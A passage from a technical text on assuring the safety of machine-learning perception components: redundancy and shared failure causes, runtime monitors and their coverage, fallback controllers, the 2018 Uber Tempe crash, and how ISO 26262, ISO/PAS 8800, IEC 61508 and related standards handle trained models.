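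This memory is a stronger version of the tracker in the simulated car, which forgets a sign after a certain number of missed frames. To hide a sign from a system with this kind of memory, an attacker has to prevent every detection as the car approaches, so the share of frames in which the detector fails hardly matters unless it is close to 100 percent. But if the system falsely detects a stop sign for only a few frames, the same memory may keep that sign until the car has braked for it.

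## Monitors, redundancy and fallback around a learned component

The sign memory in those commercial cars makes them harder to fool without improving the detector. Engineers can deliberately build in this kind of protection in four main ways.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second, different channel | The same scene, through another sensor or method | A second answer, which a voting rule combines with the first | One condition defeats both channels |
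| A runtime monitor | The model's inputs, outputs or internal activity | A decision to accept or reject the output | It accepts a dangerous error, reacts too late, or rejects too many good outputs |
| A simple verified controller | A trigger, plus trusted measurements such as speed | A safe command, such as a stop | It takes over too late, or the stop is itself dangerous |
| A restricted role for the model | The model's output | Advice, or commands within narrow limits | The people or devices that should provide the real protection don't |

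All four can make a system much safer than its model alone, but it is easy to overstate their benefit, usually by multiplying the probabilities of events that are not independent.

### Two channels and what they share

Suppose a system has two channels, each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and harm follows only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both fail together on 1 demand in a million. Now suppose that 10 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that also defeats the other. With p for the failure probability of one channel and β for the shared fraction,

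P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

For p = 10⁻³ and β = 0.1, this gives 10⁻⁴ + 8.1×10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻⁴. The second channel makes the system ten times safer instead of a thousand times. A third channel with the same weakness would add almost nothing, because it would shrink only the second term.

To claim a failure probability near 10⁻⁶ for the pair, a team has to show that β is about 0.001. By the 3/p rule, that takes about 3,000 failures of one channel in which the other still works. At one failure per 1,000 demands, collecting them takes three million demands, the same number needed to demonstrate 10⁻⁶ for the pair directly. Because ordinary testing can't support a claim of independence with fewer demands, the team needs reasons from the design, or tests under the conditions most likely to make both channels fail.

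Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the safety consultancy Adelard, calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90 percent of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1 percent. If a tenth of each sensor's misses were shared by all five, the vote would still detect about 98.4 percent. Shared causes roughly double the misses here, whereas in the two-channel example they multiplied the failures by a hundred. Shared causes matter more as the channels get better, so a successful trial with mediocre sensors is weak evidence of how well redundancy works with good ones.

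Some shared causes of failure are also easier to notice than others. Bloomfield and colleagues expect rain to make sensors err inconsistently, so that comparing their outputs exposes the problem. An object missing from all the training data is harder to notice, since all the sensors may consistently fail to identify it. Two networks trained on the same photographs would be poor protection against that, even if they ran on separate computers.

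The voting rule matters too. If a car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but also brakes for false alarms from both channels. Requiring both channels to agree reduces false alarms but causes the car to miss more obstacles.

### How much a monitor catches

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. Its example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

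- An operational-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach cone for which the team designed the network. It uses fixed rules and separate sensors, so engineers can verify it.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor measures four simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects images at the extremes of the training data.
- A model-error monitor runs after the network. It compares activity in the last layer with the activity that accompanied correct detections in training.

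The operational design domain in this example also excludes fog, but the dataset has no weather records, so the domain monitor checks only position and attitude. When Dario and colleagues added synthetic fog, blur and noise to the test images, the position data stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not detect the change. The other two monitors have to catch such cases.

If the model makes a dangerous error on a fraction p of demands, and the monitor catches a share c of those errors in time, the fraction of demands with an uncaught dangerous error is p(1 − c). Safety engineers call c the monitor's *coverage*. With p = 10⁻³, 90 percent coverage reduces this fraction to 10⁻⁴, and 99 percent coverage reduces it to 10⁻⁵.

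The estimate of remaining risk is valid only if c is measured on the model's own dangerous errors. If the model errs on 1 input in 1,000, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right on 99.9 percent of inputs, but its coverage is zero. A less obvious mistake is to measure coverage on unusual inputs. Suppose the monitor recognises 99 percent of foggy images, but half of the dangerous errors happen in clear weather, where it raises no alarm. Its coverage is then just under 50 percent, and the remaining risk is about 5×10⁻⁴, fifty times what it would be with 99 percent coverage.

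A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs can overlook failures on familiar ones. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when YOLOv8, a newer version of the detector family in the stop-sign study, had missed a person. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a random image with a missed person as more suspicious than a random image without one, so guessing gets 50 percent. On ordinary photographs, three established methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs scored 52.5, 53.3 and 54.3 percent. Presumably, most of those misses involve people who are small, hidden or in odd poses, in images that are familiar as a whole.

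Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor on examples of the detector's mistakes. It compares the detector's internal activity with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats disagreement as a warning. The monitor scored 92.9 percent on ordinary photographs and 80.3 percent on unusual images such as sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather. They acknowledge that comparing it with the other methods is somewhat unfair, because those methods had no labelled mistakes to learn from.

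The alarm threshold was set so that the monitor rejected 5 percent of the ordinary images in which the detector had found everyone. In the images the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5 percent of people, up from 64.3 percent without a monitor. In rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 percent, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted images. Across all six kinds of unusual images, the figure averaged 34.2 percent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both familiar and novel images, which contradicts its own results.

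Measuring high coverage also requires many errors. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 99 percent of dangerous errors, a team needs a sample of about 300 dangerous errors, and the monitor must catch every one. A model that makes one such error per 1,000 demands needs about 300,000 demands to produce that many, and a better model needs more.

### FAME and its 29 out of 31

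A monitor can also check a written safety rule. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents a framework called FAME for building such monitors. Engineers write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time, and a tool generates the monitoring code.

One test rule requires a camera-based detector to report each pedestrian within 30 metres of a simulated car, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90 percent of frames. The monitor that checks this rule needs less than 0.1 percent as much computing time as the detector.

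In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. Yang and Wang calculate, at 95 percent confidence, that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent of runs. If a run lasts a minute, a rate that high would mean about two needless stops an hour. In another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5 percent. With so few failures, the true share caught could be from about 79 to 99 percent, so the share of dangerous errors the monitor misses is uncertain by a factor of more than 25. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm rate for the difficult runs, where one would expect most false alarms.

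The larger problem is that Yang and Wang logged a failure whenever the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so the 93.5 percent partly measures how well the monitor agrees with itself. In one of the caught failures, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the detector's confidence dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, though it never lost the pedestrian. Whether that would have endangered anyone depends on the rest of the car. In a more convincing case, low sun blinded the camera, the detector missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, and the monitor raised the alarm because someone it had been tracking had disappeared.

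In both missed failures, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule did not apply, because it covered only objects that the detector had classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that no real pedestrian may be labelled a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it holds the true identity of every object. A car on the road has no such record, so it would need a second source of information to apply the rule.

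### False alarms and the hazard of stopping

Catching an error does not remove its risk, because the fallback may fail as well. Needless interventions can also hurt people, for instance when a car stops in fast traffic. A fuller estimate of the risk per demand is

p(1 − c) + p·c·h + f·s,

where h is the chance that the fallback fails to prevent harm after a caught error, f the chance of a false alarm, and s the chance that a needless intervention causes harm.

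This example uses p = 10⁻³ again, with made-up values for the rest. The monitor catches 90 percent of errors, the fallback fails 5 percent of the time, 1 percent of demands bring a false alarm, and one needless intervention in 1,000 causes harm. The three terms are 10⁻⁴, 4.5×10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵, totaling 1.55×10⁻⁴. The monitor has cut the risk by a factor of 6.5, whereas coverage alone would give a factor of 10. If the team then makes the monitor more sensitive, so that it catches 99 percent of errors but raises false alarms on 10 percent of demands, the uncaught errors fall to 10⁻⁵ but the harm from false alarms rises to 10⁻⁴. The total is about 1.6×10⁻⁴, slightly worse than before.

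Recent work has begun to measure both how much monitors improve safety and how much they reduce availability. Dario and colleagues report a *safety gain* for wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, a *residual hazard* for wrong outputs it accepts, and an *availability cost* for correct outputs it rejects. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses similar measures and holds that a monitor should ideally intervene only when a misperception is hazardous.

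The coverage figure should also account for timing, since an alarm that comes too late to brake is of little use. *ReAP* (2026), which predicts robot failures, is scored partly on how early in a failed run the first alarm comes, and a missed failure gets the worst possible time. It also uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no false alarm. An engineer cannot put that average into a fault tree, because a score of 90 percent could mean that the monitor catches every failure but raises false alarms in a fifth of successful runs, or that it raises no false alarms but misses a fifth of failures.

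### Whether the monitor should be learned

Bloomfield and colleagues advise against using machine learning in the *guards* that work alongside a learned sensor, because the guards need more assurance than the sensor does and learning could make them too complex to verify. In their architecture, an environment guard checks the conditions, a health guard checks the model's internal state, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits. A recovery function acts when a guard detects trouble. A simple guard can be quite useful. For example, it can limit a car's speed when a map shows a traffic light that the camera has not found.

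One candidate for a health guard is a robustness test that runs during operation. It randomly alters the most influential parts of the current input, runs the model on each altered copy, and counts how many copies get the same answer. If many don't, the guard treats the output as unreliable. This works for inputs near a decision boundary, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it does not work for unfamiliar inputs, because the model may give the same wrong answer for all the copies and so pass the test.

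Excluding learning is difficult because, as Dario and colleagues note, many vision tasks have no straightforward substitute for a neural network. The results of Zimmermann and colleagues also suggest that learned monitors catch far more of a detector's errors than simpler statistical monitors do. But a learned monitor makes errors of its own, and they may occur on the same inputs as the model's. The National Academies give a reason to expect this of novelty detectors. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so if a new kind of object differs in some other respect, the network does not detect the difference. Engineers can estimate a novelty detector's error rate by holding back some known novelties, but the estimate assumes that future novelties will resemble them, which nobody can check before deployment.

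It makes sense to use simple guards for whatever separate sensors can measure, such as position, speed, light and distance, and to credit a learned monitor only with the share of the model's actual errors it has been shown to catch. The team has to measure that share again whenever it retrains the model.

### The controller that takes over

When a guard rejects the model's output, a fallback function has to take over. Bloomfield and colleagues list a temporary course correction, reduced speed, a halt, and a return to the starting point. They would write these functions as conventional software, which engineers can verify by established methods.

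The difficulty is deciding when to switch. Engineers must define a region of operation that is safe but large enough for the system to be useful, and the system must detect that it is leaving that region while there is still time to recover. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop, and every half-second of delay in the monitor adds another 10. If engineers set the boundary early to allow for this, the fallback controller interrupts normal driving more often. The monitor also does not intervene when an output swings erratically but stays within the permitted region.

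A proof that the controller brakes correctly does not cover the information it receives. If the controller's only obstacle data comes from the camera network it is supposed to replace, both fail together. Even with no usable sensors, a car can slow down and stop in its lane, but that is safe only if the traffic behind can stop too. The National Academies recommend an earlier, gentler response. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down as it approaches. This gives the system more time to recognise the object and leaves the car with less speed to lose. A gentle response also makes false alarms less disruptive.

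### A smaller job for the model

Restricting the model's role reduces the harm an error can do, but doesn't change the model's error rate. Pai's no-entry alert only backs up the pilots, so its failure limit is a million times looser than it would be if a failure could bring down the aircraft.

That relief depends on how well the people perform when the model fails. Suppose pilots overlook a no-entry sign once in 1,000 approaches and the alert misses one sign in 5,000. Multiplying these rates gives a combined rate of 2×10⁻⁷. But if pilots mostly overlook signs in low sun, and the alert misses 10 percent of signs in that light, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁴, or 500 times higher. The engineer needs the alert's failure rate on the approaches where the pilots fail, which may be very different from its average rate.

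### The Tempe accident

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 44 mph, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

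| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
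| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; system sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |

The system detected the woman when she was about 110 metres away, and at that speed the car could have stopped in about 30 metres. A test that counted the share of frames with a detection would have given the system a high score for this encounter. But the system discarded the object's tracking history whenever the classification changed, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The classification errors mattered mainly because of how the downstream software used them.

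Uber had added the one-second braking delay out of concern that the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe.

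By a rough calculation, the car was 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. Braking immediately at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped little. Most of the lost time came earlier, during the four seconds when the system had detected her but did not predict where she was going.

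The car had a second channel, Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it while driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In many cases, slowing the car gave her time to get out of the way.

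That left the operator as the main protection. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down, including most of the last six seconds. Even if she had reacted perfectly whenever she was looking at the road, a backup that is absent a third of the time can reduce the risk by at most a factor of three. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. This is an unusual common-cause problem, because the human backup becomes less reliable as the automation seems more reliable. A few months before the accident, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

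Uber later changed the system so that it keeps an object's history when the classification changes, allows for people crossing anywhere, and brakes hard without delay even when braking can only reduce the impact. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

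## Adapting car and industrial safety standards

Safety standards exist to make developers find and justify design decisions like Uber's before a car reaches the road. But the committees that wrote the main standards for cars and industrial machinery had hand-written code in mind, and are still working out which requirements a trained model can meet.

### Software requirements written for programmers

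ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars. Part 6, on software, prescribes a development process that becomes stricter as the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) rises from A to D, but it sets no limit on how often a program may fail. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through Part 6 of the 2011 edition clause by clause to see what could apply to a component trained on labelled examples.

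Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods in ISO 26262, from naming conventions to formal proof. For each automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), the standard highly recommends a method, recommends it or takes no position. Some of these methods cannot be used on trained models, which have no complete specification and whose internal logic people cannot read. To measure how much of the standard still applies, Salay and Czarnecki gave each highly recommended method two points and each recommended method one. They then calculated the share of points that belonged to usable methods, averaged over the four ASILs.

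| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable logic | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but unreadable logic | 26% | 97% |

A vision network usually has both problems at once, a case the scoring does not cover. A method that works under both conditions must also work under each one separately, so at most 26 percent of the verification points and about half of the testing points can remain. These figures are shares of a list of methods, though, and half the methods may provide more or less than half the assurance.

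Fault-tolerance methods transfer best to machine learning. Range checks, external monitors and parallel redundancy work for a neural network much as they do for conventional code. Most other methods need to be reinterpreted.

| Requirement for code | Problem with a trained model | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A specification of each unit, detailed enough to program from | Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like | A partial specification, plus requirements on the data |
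| Design rules, such as limits on pointers and jumps | Weights contain neither | None yet; Salay and Czarnecki call this a gap |
| Code review by walk-through and inspection | Reviewers cannot follow the logic | The most interpretable model that can do the job, and an analysis of why each test passed or failed |
| Structural coverage: tests must exercise the statements, branches and conditions in the code | A single image can run nearly all the code | Coverage of the input space, supplemented by measures such as the share of neurons activated |
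| Test cases derived from requirements, input classes, boundary values and experience | They work only as far as the partial specification goes | The same methods, used for training data as well as tests |

Salay and Czarnecki amend three of the standard's requirements and add twelve. The first new requirement rules out machine learning wherever ordinary code would work. With suitable sensors, engineers can specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 metres", but they can't do the same for "detect pedestrians". If the car only has to avoid hitting things, the obstacle requirement is enough.

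Where learning is unavoidable, the team writes down whatever it can. A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, for instance, so a monitor can reject anything taller. The team can also list *invariants*, which are changes to the input that should leave the output the same:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every input I,

where F is the component and g a change such as adding snow. Robustness tests fit in here. The formula resembles local robustness, but g is a condition found on real roads instead of any disturbance smaller than ε. Taken literally, one sign that the network recognises in clear weather and misses in snow violates the requirement. A usable version would have to state how many violations are tolerable.

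Part 6 of ISO 26262 does not help developers set an acceptable error rate for a learned component. It lists robustness as a goal of unit testing, but there the term means that software should handle errors properly, for example by rejecting a corrupted message. It also requires tests to show that a unit meets its specification, so developers must treat every failed test as serious at every ASIL. The standard does accept a low failure rate for hardware. Salay and Czarnecki would set a learned component's acceptable error rate according to its safety requirements and ASIL, and rely on the architecture to handle the remaining errors, but they do not give a formula for the rate.

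### How three car standards divide the work

In Tempe, the car's sensors and software seem to have worked as designed. Most of what went wrong therefore falls outside ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions. Two newer documents cover other ways a car can be dangerous.

| Document | What it covers | Example for a sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Malfunctions caused by broken hardware or faulty design | A stuck memory bit corrupts the camera image |
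| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functions that work as built but are not good enough, and foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides the sign from the camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of AI elements | The training data contained too few signs in snow |

The categories overlap, since a shortage of snowy training images also makes the function inadequate. Salako and Muhammad describe ISO/PAS 8800 as tailoring and extending the other two standards for AI. In August 2026 they still used the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 as their baseline.

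The standards also differ in which hazards they require engineers to examine. ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), where higher numbers are worse. Its table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. A lower total gives QM ("quality management"), which means ordinary good practice is enough.

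Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) show in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* how a dangerous perception error can get the lowest ISO 26262 rating, QM. Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. On a road beside a motorway, the software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers the function. They rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which adds up to 6, or QM. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of this step and requires an assessment of the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero. A team that followed only ISO 26262 could leave the perception model out of its safety analysis.

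Controllability is a problem for driverless cars because ISO 26262 defines it by the driver's timely reactions. With no driver to react, the same event would rate C3, raising the total to ASIL A. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the car's own fallback by how reliably it reaches a safe state in time. The rating would use the lower confidence limit of the success rate measured under stated conditions. Evidence about the fallback would then directly affect the risk rating.

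### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known by its number ISO/PAS 8800, appeared in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard. This one applies to AI in series-production road vehicles and focuses on machine learning. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, sets out many of its requirements alongside a worked example for BSI, the British standards body. The lifecycle has these main activities, which a team repeats as it finds problems:

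1. The team derives safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle and defines the space of possible inputs. If the AI system meets a requirement only for some inputs, the team reports this to the vehicle's engineers.
2. It specifies the data, analyses how gaps in them could violate a safety requirement, and traces each data requirement to the safety requirement it supports.
3. It justifies the choice of AI technology and adds protective measures to the architecture.
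4. It tests AI components separately and after integration, then confirms that the AI system meets its requirements inside the vehicle.
5. It analyses the system for possible errors and their causes, with tools such as fault trees, and revises the requirements, data or design.
6. It assembles the evidence into an argument that no unreasonable risk remains.
7. After release, it monitors the system, responds to new risks and re-approves every modified version.

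In the first step, the team derives requirements from a set of safety properties, one of which is robustness. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists it among the standard's model-related properties, together with generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. If the requirement is to cope with rain, the team then requires rainy images in the data and tests in rain. It uses the results as evidence in the safety argument.

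ISO/PAS 8800 sets no robustness threshold. Every test of an AI component needs a pass/fail criterion, which the team must choose and justify. The final draft that ISO put to a vote in August 2024 has subclauses on designing metrics and thresholds and on the role of quantitative targets, but it gives no method for deriving a required score from an ASIL. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, complains that this makes it hard for machine learning to meet automotive safety standards.

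Teams that invent their own thresholds can easily contradict themselves. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues require their location check to lose less than 1 percent of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad. They also require at least 99 percent correct classifications, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. But the check produces at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in the time that the other limit allows one.

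One proposal connects the model's scores to the safety of the vehicle. The development team measures the rate of hazardous events in tests, compares it with a target such as one per million kilometres, and tightens the model's requirements until the system meets the target. This rightly bases the final check on the whole system, but by the 3/p rule, each new version would need to drive three million kilometres without a hazardous event to demonstrate that it meets that target.

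ISO/PAS 8800 lists robustness testing among its methods for value alignment, meaning that a system's behaviour matches human values. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) describes this testing as robustness evaluation on a well-defined task, and finds the document's methods incomplete for language models. A voice assistant in a car may receive any request, so it lacks the well-defined task that a sign detector has.

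### A battery and a stop sign

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a neural network that estimates how full a car battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. They considered the two standards sufficient without ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras.

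The work was divided by component, with ISO/PAS 8800 covering the trained model and the AI system as a whole, and ISO 26262 covering the vehicle function and all conventional parts, including pre-processing code. A simple monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. If the monitor cannot catch every dangerous failure, some safety requirements stay with the network.

To test robustness, Skoglund and colleagues used an existing network that takes voltage, current and temperature over 300 time steps as input. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures, including signals that stick at one value. The researchers simulated stuck bits by forcing one bit at a time to 0 or 1 in the 64-bit numbers that represent the three inputs. With 62 bit positions, three inputs and two values, there are 372 possible faults. They compared the network's estimates under these faults with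 its estimates for the unaltered data.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors, and temperature faults caused the smallest. When bits stuck at 0, the temperature readings changed more than any other input, but this had the least effect on the estimates. An engineer who ranked the inputs only by how much the faults changed them would therefore have got the order wrong.

The test does not establish safety. Skoglund and colleagues set no limit on the acceptable error, and they report its size but not its direction, although the worst hazard comes only from estimates that are too low. The data also come from discharging batteries, whereas overcharging happens during charging. A simple range check may catch some of the faults, because the damaging stuck-at-1 faults double or quadruple a reading, which often pushes it above the top of its range. The monitor is less reassuring because it uses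 voltage, the input whose faults did the most damage, so a faulty voltage sensor could cause errors in both the network and the monitor. Skoglund and colleagues leave the evaluation of the monitor to later work.

Hawkins's example for BSI, a stop-sign detector, includes a pass mark. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without giving the number. Hawkins uses this limit and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the detector correctly identify the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and position errors. Hawkins combines these requirements into a single one, that the model achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 and maintain it across a list of conditions.

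| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector finds 95 percent of signs. Average precision averages the detector's precision over all levels of recall, so a detector that finds 90 percent of signs and never gives a false alarm scores 0.90. That detector would meet the model requirement but fail the safety requirement from which the model requirement was derived. Hawkins notes that the team must justify the threshold against the safety requirements, but the example doesn't include that justification. Even a 95 percent detection rate, if averaged over all signs, would let the detector miss one sign in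 twenty throughout the approach.

The list of conditions is easier to defend, because it comes from the operational design domain. It also shows how much data such a requirement needs. The conditions' values can combine in 1,728 ways, and the data must include every combination that can occur. If all of them can occur, a set of about 52,000 images has an average of about 30 per combination. Showing each of the 43 kinds of sign once in every combination would take 74,304 images. Hawkins makes up for a shortage of heavy-rain images with synthetic ones.

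The model is supposed to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The main robustness result is that the selected model keeps its score of 0.90 on artificially hazy images up to a haze setting of 0.5. To compare this with a driver's performance, the team would have to know how far a person can see at that setting.

Skoglund and colleagues took their disturbances from a standard list of sensor failures, while Hawkins used road conditions. A vehicle needs both kinds of test because a sensor failure, such as a stuck bit in a camera, can occur in fog. Neither study measured how the disturbances affected the vehicle, so neither tests the link between the model's score and harm.

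More examples may follow, because ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision (stage 90.92) on 10 February 2026. The document remains valid in the meantime. Two preliminary revision projects are listed as abandoned, but ISO has registered full projects for a series of standards to be called ISO 8800. Part 1 will cover vocabulary. ISO describes Part 2 as general requirements for any AI technology, with later parts to add detail for methods such as machine learning. According to DIN, the German standards institute, work began on 2 June 2026 on two technical reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Guidance on thresholds would fit best in the second report.

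### IEC 61508 and industrial machinery

ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry. IEC 61508 assigns a range of failure rates to each safety integrity level (SIL). A safety function that acts on demand may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands at SIL 1, and between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 at SIL 4. For software, the standard prescribes methods instead, as ISO 26262 does. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

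ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, gives guidance on AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for designing safety functions. It classifies each application by what the AI does and by how well engineers can assure the technology.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
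|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically, as in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Helps to develop the system, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two |

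Existing safety standards are enough for Class I technology. Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. Nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods for Class III technology, and the guidance advises against using it where it could affect safety.

A network that detects people near a robot arm and stops the arm would be at level A1. Whether it belongs in Class II or Class III depends on whether robustness tests and other methods can show enough risk reduction, which the engineer still has to judge. If the design is changed so that a conventional light curtain stops the arm whenever someone reaches in, and the network only plans the arm's movements, the network may fall to level C or D and need much less evidence.

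ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains guidance but no requirements, so a company cannot claim conformity with it. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the first part in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A catalogue copy from August 2026 still lists TR 5469 as current.

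Railways in Europe use EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and, like IEC 61508, lists software methods by integrity level. EU rules let a railway show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. A camera that looks for obstacles ahead of a driverless train has no established code to follow, and the nearest comparison is a human driver. An explicit estimate requires the probability that the network misses an obstacle in service. The loss of accuracy that Sahu and Carlan measured in synthetic fog could help estimate that probability, but only with data on how often fog occurs and how often the network misses an obstacle because it marked the track poorly.

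Medical-device software follows IEC 62304, which assigns it to class A, B or C according to how badly a failure could hurt someone. Developers must assume when choosing the class that the software will fail, so a good robustness score does not lower the class, though a safeguard outside the software can. The score matters in the wider risk analysis under ISO 14971, where the manufacturer estimates how likely a wrong output is to harm a patient, for instance because a doctor overlooks the error. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can get advance approval for planned changes to a model, such as retraining, and for the tests that each new version must pass.

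### Fixed test lists or goal-based arguments

Most of these standards list methods. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, instead requires a complete safety case and lets the developer choose the methods and pass marks. Shinde and colleagues call it non-prescriptive. Pavlitska and colleagues checked nine standards, reports and laws for coverage of five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They found that only UL 4600 covered all five and that ISO 26262 covered none.

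The best argument for this approach comes from ISO 26262. An earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), found that about 40 percent of the standard's 34 methods for individual software units did not apply to machine learning. It recommends that the standard specify what a method must achieve instead of the method itself. For example, a requirement to find out whether the tests exercised the whole component would still make sense for a neural network, unlike a requirement to measure branch coverage. A list of robustness tests could become outdated in the same way. It would also encourage developers to train for the listed tests, which can make a model worse in other conditions, as happened with the attack-hardened models that did much worse than an ordinary one in synthetic fog.

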